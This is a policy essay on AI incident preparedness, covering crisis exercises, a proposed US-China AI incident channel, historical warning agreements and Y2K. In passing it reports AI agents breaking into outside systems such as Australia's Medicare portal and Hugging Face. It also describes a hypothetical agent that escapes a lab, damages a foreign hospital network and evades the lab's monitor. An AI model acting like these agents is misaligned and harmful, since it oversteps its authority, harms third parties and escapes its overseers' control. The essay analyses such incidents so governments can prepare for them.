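American officials have rehearsed with labs directly. CISA held a four-hour exercise on an AI-related cyber incident in June 2024, with companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and a second one that September. In January 2025 it drew on both to publish a voluntary playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The playbook deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, so it would have been less help in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents were the attackers.

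In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the years before a crisis, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop AI. They choose what to research, what to deploy and whether to cooperate. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races between teams were destabilising and that no team delayed deploying a system for the sake of safety. It also reports that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

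After 43 games, that last result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rules may explain it. A game about a race rewards teams for moving fast, and players know that nobody will really die. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a real company sometimes delays, at least under pressure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results themselves. Another team could usefully run it with different rules, such as heavy losses for a company whose product causes an accident.

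The labs rehearse too, but outsiders know little about it. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through the political aftermath of an AI disaster. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it did not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. No lab has published who took part or what it changed afterwards. The report is good evidence that executives take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that they could handle the cyberattack itself.

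### Hurricane Pam

None of these AI exercises has yet been followed by a disaster like the one it rehearsed. Three older exercises were, and those disasters show how much rehearsal can achieve.

In July 2004 about 300 local, state and federal officials met in Baton Rouge for Hurricane Pam, an exercise funded by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In the scenario, a hurricane flooded New Orleans, and the organisers projected more than 60,000 deaths. Over eight days, the participants drafted plans for search and rescue, shelter and medical care. They spent much less time on how to evacuate people without cars before the storm.

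FEMA then cancelled most of the follow-up meetings to save less than $15,000 in travel costs, a Senate investigation later found. In spring 2005 Louisiana's transport department accepted responsibility for evacuating people who had no transport, but by the end of August it had made no plan.

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans. The exercise helped most where participants had finished a plan. State wildlife officers rescued people by boat and took them to high ground, and doctors set up medical staging areas, much as planned. The exercise helped very little with transport, which participants had put off planning. Tens of thousands of people had stayed in the city, many of them without cars, and survivors waited days for buses.

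### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in Britain in October 2016. The organisers concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 detailed lessons. One concerned local officials' doubts that care homes could support the patients whom hospitals planned to discharge.

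The government acted on some of this. Officials drafted emergency legislation, which helped them write the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020. But according to evidence at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they had completed only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Between mid-March and mid-April that year, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, and for most of that time did not routinely test them for the virus.

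Even if officials had completed all 22, they would have been ready only for influenza. A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. Participants asked for work on quarantine and contact tracing, and Britain had no national plan for either in 2020. An AI ministry could likewise rehearse both a break-in and a pathogen, then act on the lessons from only one.

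### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the organisers projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Participants could not agree on which federal department was in charge. States did not know how to ask for supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks and other equipment.

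The department had a draft report by October 2019. White House officials later pointed to a September order to improve influenza vaccines, but the main weaknesses remained. In March 2020 states were bidding against each other for masks and ventilators, and President Trump put FEMA in charge of coordination in place of the health department during the emergency.

In the few months between the exercise and the pandemic, officials could have settled who was in charge, though they could hardly have built mask factories. After-action reports tend to list both kinds of correction together, but a government should make the quick, cheap ones first because it doesn't know how long it has before a crisis.

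### Prophetic exercises and useful ones

Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are famous because disasters followed. Governments run hundreds of exercises that few people remember, and an after-action report with 22 lessons will usually contain a few that match the next emergency. These three cases are therefore better evidence that governments often leave known weaknesses in place than that exercises are good at prediction. Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), after finding the same problems with communication, planning and leadership in one American disaster after another.

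A South Korean exercise had a better result. On 17 December 2019, infectious-disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family came back from China with an unknown pneumonia. Reuters reported that they designed a method for identifying the pathogen and used it when the first suspected Covid-19 patients appeared a few weeks later. The specialists in the exercise were the ones who would do this work in a real outbreak, and they could themselves fix the problems it revealed. South Korea had also reformed its health system after an outbreak of MERS in 2015, so the exercise only partly explains its fast testing.

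### What reviews of exercises measure

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Elena Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the research on these exercises. Most studies asked participants about their confidence and knowledge, often just after the exercise, and the answers were usually positive. Few looked at how the same people performed in a real emergency.

Participants' confidence after an exercise is weak evidence that they would respond better in a crisis. People who have spent a day on an exercise may want to think it was worthwhile, and some will become more confident without becoming more competent. What participants know is a better measure, but knowledge fades. Many failures in a crisis also happen between organisations. Even if every participant knows her own job, nobody may tell the fire service what the police have decided.

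In May 2016 the emergency services in Manchester rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping centre. The police duty officer had too many tasks at once, and important information reached the other services late. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The duty officer was again overwhelmed, and firefighters took more than two hours to arrive. The public inquiry found that the police had not learned the lesson of the exercise. Skryabina and colleagues studied health staff who had responded to the bombing and found that those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared for it. The exercises may well have helped health staff do their own work better, but a survey of participants' confidence would not have revealed the problem with the duty officer.

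A government could get better evidence on whether rehearsals help by timing how agencies respond to a test. Suppose 20 agencies are due to rehearse AI incidents this year. Officials could pick ten at random to go first. Before the other ten rehearse, officials could send all 20 an unannounced test notice and time how long each takes to pass it to the right person. If the ten that rehearsed take two hours on average and the others take nine, the rehearsal probably helped. With only 20 agencies, a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

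### Secrecy, scripts and lobbying

The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, five months after The Guardian published a leaked copy. Secrecy has some justification, because people admit mistakes more freely in private, and a report on weak defences could help an attacker. But it also protects officials who leave the weaknesses unfixed. Outsiders could not ask about the care homes if they did not know that local officials had doubts. A ministry could withhold the details of a vulnerability and still publish each planned fix, its deadline and who is responsible for it.

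Organisers sometimes arrange for an exercise to succeed. In 2002 the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that reportedly cost $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired general, commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. They had some reason to refloat the ships, since thousands of troops were waiting for the rest of the exercise, but they then claimed the game had confirmed the military's new concepts. An AI exercise would be similarly empty if the lab wrote the scenario so that its shutdown command always worked.

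Exercises can also persuade. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise in June 2001, the organisers assumed that each early case would infect about ten other people. Later that year, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that the number would be between 3.5 and 6. The exercise made a strong impression on senior officials and added to the pressure for smallpox vaccination, though the anthrax letters that autumn and fear of Iraq also contributed. The gap in preparedness that the organisers warned about was real, but after a two-day exercise, players tend to remember the disaster and forget that it resulted from an assumption someone chose.

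One reason to be careful with the labs' rehearsals is that they may serve to promote the laws the labs prefer. Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a first disaster. Legislators do need to understand AI before then, but an exercise in which a lab's preferred law resolves the crisis is a sales presentation, even if the lab honestly believes in the law. RAND's games raise a milder version of the problem. Donors concerned about catastrophic AI risk helped fund the Robot Insurgency report, and the researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control. RAND says the donors had no influence on the findings, and it names them, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

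An official can guard against this by asking to play the scenario twice. In the second run, someone with no stake in the result should change one important assumption, such as whether the lab tells the truth or whether the agent can copy itself. If the players want the same law both times, the case for it does not depend on that assumption.

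## Warning other governments

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games could not tell whether China was behind the attack. A real government could at least ask Beijing. One way to do this is through an incident channel, a standing line between two governments for urgent messages. A government can use it to report that an agent from one of its labs has got into a foreign system, or to ask whether an agent in its own hospitals came from a lab in the other country.

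### What the channel has to contain

Each government first needs a named office with someone on duty at all hours. The duty officer must understand an AI lab's logs or be able to reach someone who does. The officer also needs permission to acknowledge a message and say "we are checking" without asking a minister, because the first reply is the most urgent and usually the least sensitive.

The two governments then agree on a list of events that require a message. The list might include a lab's agent entering a system in the other country, a lab losing track of a copy of a model, and an essential service failing when the evidence suggests the cause is across the border. Without a list, each duty officer has to guess what the other side would want to know.

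Warnings in a fixed format take less time to translate. The format could include fields for the affected system, the time, what the agent is doing, whether it is still running, what the sender wants and when the next message will come. It should also have a field for what the sender does not yet know, so that officials don't delay a message until they can fill in everything.

The recipient must be able to tell that a message is genuine. In mid-2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers with AI-generated voice and text messages. Codes that the two offices exchange in person would defeat that trick. The line should also run on separate equipment, since an agent that has got into a ministry's network might be able to read or block its email.

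Both sides should send test messages at odd hours and on public holidays, and record how long the other takes to answer. Each government also needs to require its own labs to report to it, or it will have nothing to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American government's broadcaster, VOA, that both countries would need such reporting systems before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

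### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Contact resumed under President Trump, and in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI.

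A near miss at sea became public just before the United States and China agreed on a channel. On 18 September CNN reported that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. In the retelling in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu suggests that the scare led to the channel, but it bases this on the order of the dates, and neither government has connected the two.

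On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Four days later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm that China had agreed to a hotline, and the spokesman referred the question to other departments (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026).

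After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House confirmed a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for incidents in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on 25 September. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. China's foreign ministry announced both but called the technology AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

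The governments also attached different limits to the agreement. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry, asked whether China was now following the American approach, replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum, though China was willing to keep talking to the US (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

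### What Bessent said and what November settled

Bessent gave the fullest official description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, and the Treasury released the text the next day. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which draws on that text, he said the two countries are creating a direct line so that each can promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He also expected them to exchange good practice for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

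Bessent described the channel as work in progress, though some news outlets reported it as if it already existed. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

His wording also leaves out a likely case, in which the victim does not know whose agent attacked it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. A government can report an incident with its own models only if it knows the model is its own, so the victim needs a channel for asking whose agent it was.

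Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails", again without giving details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

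Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement from the meeting, so a duty officer would have no text to consult.

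The leaders' meeting was apparently separate from the exchange due by November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, He and Bessent chaired a first round in September, and both sides have confirmed the next for the 27th. Accounts published up to the last week of November give no result from that session. Public information so far doesn't answer any of the practical questions about the channel, including who will staff it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

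### Doubts about the channel

The first American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu reports that the governments disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China does not want the United States to set the definition alone. Letting each government judge for itself would be easy to agree on, but a government could then stay silent about almost any incident and claim to have kept its word.

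American experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo told VOA that an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victims of incidents in 2026 had been Chinese, the United States would have had several cases to report under Triolo's threshold but probably none under Chan's.

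With a low threshold, staff would use the channel regularly and learn how their counterparts work. They would also send many messages about trivial break-ins, and a government might worry that it was giving its rival a list of its labs' failures. The best compromise may be a low threshold for sending a short technical notice and a high one for alerting a minister. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, similarly says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

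Secrecy is a harder problem, because to explain how an agent got into a hospital, the United States might have to describe an unpatched software flaw that China's hackers could use elsewhere. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect such information. The two governments could limit the first message to what the victim needs to stop the damage, and report the flaw itself to the software's maker.

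The channel also depends on political relations that change quickly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent's remark in May suggests that the United States may be talking because it is ahead. In that case, American officials may lose interest in the channel if China catches up. Both countries would then have dangerous systems and need the channel more.

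### Four earlier agreements

Governments have built warning systems for other dangers that could cross borders or start a war. The four systems below differ mainly in how precisely they define the event that requires a message.

| Agreement | Condition for a message | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as either leader judges it | The other leader | None |
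| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | A manoeuvre or planned activity that endangers ships or aircraft | Ships nearby, then the other navy | Signals at once, usually 3 to 5 days' notice of planned dangers |
| Nuclear accident notification convention, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | "Forthwith" |
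| International Health Regulations, 2005 | "Yes" to at least two of four questions about a disease outbreak or similar event | World Health Organization (WHO) | 24 hours after an assessment, which may take 48 |

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev ended up broadcasting an important one on the radio. A hotline between Washington and Moscow opened the following August. It was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, so that each leader could write in his own language and think before answering. Operators tested it every hour, often with passages from literature. They needed to because the cable could be damaged, as it was when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it.

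The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, by mistake, President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet commanders who saw the planes could otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that when the first Soviet message of the war arrived, the line ended at the Pentagon and staff had to connect it to the White House. Hourly tests of the cable over the previous four years had not covered that connection.

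Governments could still lie over the hotline. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed its leader.

The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with smaller dangers. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, stop simulating attacks and use a shared set of signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that dangerous incidents had fallen from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40. Lehman had reason to praise his own navy's agreement, but the navies kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War, which suggests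 both found it useful.

The agreement failed where the governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans claimed a right to pass through those waters and the Soviet Union denied it, a dispute that no signal book could settle. An AI channel would have the same difficulty if one side thought its agents were free to collect data from foreign websites and the other considered this intrusion.

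States adopted the convention on nuclear accidents because the Soviet Union did not promptly warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. The convention, adopted five months later, requires states to name contact points and to report the time, place and nature of an accident.

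In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility and no state reported an accident. The levels over Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have had a duty to notify other countries. A government that failed to report an AI incident would be harder to catch, because an agent's traffic can pass through rented servers in several countries and leaves no chemical signature.

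### The health regulations in early 2020

The WHO's members have the most detailed rule. Officials ask whether an event's effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it is likely to spread abroad and whether other countries may restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are "yes", the state must notify the WHO. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a state to verify them.

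That second power mattered on 31 December 2019, when WHO staff learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. They asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. By then Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome, but the world got it only on 11 January, when one team published it without official permission. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. On 22 and 23 January, the WHO's emergency committee split over whether to declare an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January.

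Other governments therefore received a warning under the regulations, though it was late and incomplete. Many did little for most of February. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 criticised both the slow alert and the weeks governments wasted after it. A faster warning from Wuhan would have helped most in countries that were ready to act on it.

The four questions are a good model for AI because an official can answer them before she knows the cause. An AI version might ask the following:

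1. Could the event injure people or interrupt an essential service?
2. Is an agent, or a copy of one, still running or unaccounted for?
3. Has it entered a government or military system?
4. Could the other country reasonably mistake it for a deliberate attack?

Two "yes" answers would require a message within 24 hours. The Medicare case in Australia would have qualified under the third and fourth questions, even though the agent had stopped long before and nobody was hurt. A brief intrusion into a small shop's website probably would not qualify. The fourth question is the least precise, but it covers the cases most likely to start a conflict.

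### Military lines that went unanswered

China and the United States already have phone lines for military emergencies, but Chinese officials have often not answered them. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan on 1 April 2001 and made an emergency landing on the island, the American embassy tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. The two countries agreed on a direct telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that such lines had rung for hours in empty rooms.

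In August 2022 China suspended several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the US House speaker, visited Taiwan. These included regular meetings about safety at sea, the nearest equivalent to the naval reviews that survived the Cold War. The following February the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and its defence secretary asked for a call the same day. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

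Chinese analysts explain the reluctance to answer crisis calls by arguing that a reliable line would make it safer for American planes and ships to operate close to China, where Beijing would prefer them not to be. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. And a Chinese duty officer may lack the authority to speak before the leadership has decided what to say.

The record includes some better examples. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and assured him that none was coming. The two had spoken before, and the call addressed a fear China already had. The September agreement on AI also included a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

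An AI hotline might work better than the military ones if technical staff run it and both countries' leaders authorise them to acknowledge every message. It should also be separate from other diplomacy, so that the angry side would lose something by suspending it. Even with these precautions, messages might go unanswered during a crisis over Taiwan.

### Why a government might stay silent

A government that reports a danger early may suffer for it. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa quickly identified and announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19. Britain restricted flights from the region within about a day and many other countries followed, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The next country to find a variant could see that South Africa's openness had led to travel restrictions. A government that reports a runaway AI agent can expect demands for compensation,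 and perhaps restrictions on its labs' products abroad.

A warning can also reveal a capability. If an American AI agent gets past a Chinese firewall that experts thought secure, China's army would learn from an honest report what American models can do. China could also ask "is this yours?" after every intrusion and use the answers to work out which ones came from American spies. The governments could agree to answer only for labs and companies, but if American labs have a record of answering promptly, a clear "no" from all of them would still suggest that spies were responsible.

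Both governments might therefore prefer to stay silent, but the other side may take silence as a sign of an attack. A simple calculation shows how a channel changes this. Suppose a hospital network in China fails and investigators trace the cause to an agent on American servers. Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it was a deliberate American attack and an 80 per cent chance that it was an accident. Suppose also that, with a working channel, the United States would report 70 per cent of real accidents within 12 hours and would falsely report 10 per cent of attacks as accidents.

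If a message arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.02 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 3%.

If 12 hours pass in silence, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%.

Without a channel, Beijing would expect no message, so silence would not change the estimate of 20 per cent. A channel therefore makes silence more alarming. Much of that silence would come from American officials who did not yet know about the accident. They can reduce the danger by replying quickly that they don't know and are looking into it.

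The message is useful only because Beijing believes an attacker would rarely send it. If Beijing thought an attacker would send it 70 per cent of the time, its estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Governments do lie on such lines, as Brezhnev did in his answer to Carter. The message is more credible with evidence, such as the lab's instructions to the agent and the log of what it did, though a skilled attacker could forge both.

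### An agent in a foreign hospital

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. In the invented case below, the same hospital network is in Chengdu, and a lab in California is training an agent that has got onto the internet without anyone at the lab knowing.

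| Hours after the failure | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prescription systems stop and ambulances go elsewhere | The same |
| 6 | Investigators trace an AI agent to servers in Oregon. Security officials in Beijing suspect an attack | The same, but China's duty officer sends the server addresses and times, and asks whether a lab is responsible |
| 7 | China's embassy in Washington looks for someone to call | The American duty officer acknowledges the message, says she doesn't know, and contacts the labs and the server's owner |
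| 18 | The lab's own monitor has not raised an alarm. News of an "American cyberattack" is spreading in China | The lab finds the agent from the addresses and stops it. The hospital sees the activity end |
| 20 | Officials in Beijing discuss what to do in return | The United States sends the lab's account, and China's investigators compare it with their own logs |

The channel saves time mainly by getting the victim's evidence to the lab. Until hour 18 the lab has no reason to search, and a search without addresses might take days. When the agent stops, China also learns that the Americans can control it, although this alone doesn't prove they never intended the damage.

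The right-hand column applies only if the labs answer. No federal law requires them to, so the American duty officer could only ask. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, the two governments would have to look for the operator together. A Chinese agent could also turn up in an American hospital, so Washington should decide which answers it would want from Beijing and be ready to give the same ones.

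### Scientists who talk across the divide

Experts can often meet when their governments will not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West since October 2023, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Researchers from Brookings and Tsinghua University have held separate talks on AI and national security since 2019.

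The best-known precedent is Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. In 1962 participants suggested that sealed seismic stations could detect secret nuclear tests without letting foreign inspectors roam the country. Both governments took up the idea but couldn't agree on the details, and the 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests. The scientists had still given diplomats a concrete proposal to discuss, and the AI dialogues could realistically aim to do the same.

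These meetings can produce shared definitions, and they let scientists judge who on the other side is careful and honest. During an incident, a professor in Beijing might learn from a friend in Montreal which lab to ask. But neither can order a lab to stop an agent, and an official might mistake a private message for a government's position. Chinese participants also have less freedom to contradict their government in public. The scientists' signatures show that experts agree on a danger, but they are much weaker evidence of what either government would do.

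### Countries outside the line

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare portal. Most governments have no leading lab, so they would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on a warning.

A government outside an international organisation can protect itself to some extent, but it has to act on less information. Taiwan, which is not a member of the WHO, emailed the organisation on 31 December 2019 to ask about the illness in Wuhan. Its officials later complained that they got an acknowledgement but no useful information. They had already begun checking passengers on flights from the city.

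The nuclear convention offers a better model because it requires a state to warn every country that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. A similar rule for AI would require the United States or China to tell a third country within a day if an agent from one of their labs had entered that country's systems. No body yet plays the IAEA's role for AI. The international network of AI institutes could start relaying these warnings among its members, but China is not one of them. A UN office would reach every country, but it would also give the most cautious governments the most reason to withhold details.

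Middle powers do not have to wait for a global system. Australia, for example, could ask each lab for a direct contact and offer its own number in return. Messages would then reach Canberra faster than if they went through Washington. A group of countries could share one duty office, as smaller states might struggle to employ people who can interpret a lab's logs at any hour. Labs in China may be less willing to sign up, and a direct line does not help when a lab does not know what its agent is doing. In those cases, countries outside the bilateral line still need the American and Chinese offices to answer their questions.

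## Judging whether preparation worked

If a year passes without an urgent message between Washington and Beijing, outsiders won't know whether the labs controlled their agents well, both countries were lucky, or a duty officer failed to send a warning. All preparation has this problem, because the absence of a crisis can mean either that the preparation worked or that the danger was never serious.

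A government can compare places that prepared with similar places that did not. It can also watch how its arrangements perform in a small incident, such as the Medicare case, which tested Australia's public inbox. Or it can measure things that should matter in a crisis, such as how quickly officials answer a call at night. Comparisons give the most direct evidence but are hard to make fairly because the countries and companies that prepare most are often the ones in most danger.

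### Measures an AI programme could publish

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from event to detection | From the agent's first unauthorised action to the lab's first record of it | It omits events that nobody has found |
| Hours from detection to notice | From that record to the first message to the affected organisation | Staff may put off recording an incident |
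| Share of incidents that outsiders found first | Cases where a victim, journalist or researcher told the lab | It depends on how hard outsiders look |
| Share of exercise findings corrected on time | A separate team checks each correction | Organisers may list only easy findings |
| Share of contacts that answered | Unannounced calls at night and on holidays | The person who answers may have no authority |
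| Hours from a test notice to a decision | Someone sends an invented notice to an ordinary inbox | Staff may recognise the test |

Delays in 2026 were long, but they were not all measured to the same kind of event. TechRadar lists 72 days for Anthropic's false police tip, ending when Anthropic detected it; 84 days for the Medicare break-in, ending when OpenAI told Australia; and about four months for Google's case in May, ending when Google confirmed it publicly. Ranking the three labs by these numbers would therefore mean very little.

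A lab should publish its longest notification delay as well as its median. If it sends nine notices within a day of detection and a tenth after 29 days, its median delay is still a day or less. An outside auditor should check the recorded detection times against the original alerts, because a lab can shorten its reported delay by recording a detection late.

### The year 2000 problem

Governments and companies had the same difficulty proving that their work on the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had prevented harm. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so computers could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some failures came early, and by 1997 a grocer in Michigan was suing the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

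President Clinton created a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American response to Y2K, and John Koskinen chaired it. The council set up more than 20 working groups, each of which brought a federal agency together with an industry's trade associations, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The groups checked each other's industries as well as their own. Telephone companies, for example, wanted to know whether power companies would be ready.

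Before Y2K, companies had reasons to keep quiet about faulty products, as labs do now. A customer might sue over a statement that turned out to be wrong, and competitors worried that sharing information might violate antitrust law. In October 1998 Congress limited the liability of companies that shared Y2K information in good faith and eased some of the antitrust concerns. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix problems before going to court.

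Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen later said probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. In February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under UN auspices, with World Bank funding. It reported sending bulletins to more than 400 people in over 170 countries about every ten days and supporting 45 regional conferences (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). By the second UN meeting, in June 1999, nearly all the participating countries had a serious national programme.

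The United States and Russia also worried that a computer fault could make an early-warning system falsely report a missile attack. Russia broke off cooperation in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but resumed it that September. From 30 December to 15 January, American and Russian officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado so each side could assure the other that it had not launched an attack.

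Koskinen's council ran a coordination centre with about 175 to 200 staff, who rated each sector green, yellow or red. They worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). The reporting system had problems in a December exercise but worked during the date change. Emergency managers in all 50 states were also on duty, in direct contact with FEMA.

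Hundreds of computers failed, but none of the failures caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments arrived late, a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, and emergency phone lines had trouble in several places.

The organisations then closed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the international centre was due to close the next day, and the president's council had closed by April. In June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent joint warning centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The Super Intelligence Force may also close after its 120 days, so somebody should decide before February who will keep its contacts.

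### Did countries that spent less do as well?

The US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $200 billion to $500 billion. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article in Slate, reported the sceptics' argument that Italy and Paraguay had spent little yet seemed to do as well as the United States.

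In an interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs, Koskinen answered that developing countries depended less on computers and could use what others had already learned. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare. Some late starters postponed the problem by setting their clocks back, or kept extra staff ready to run services by hand.

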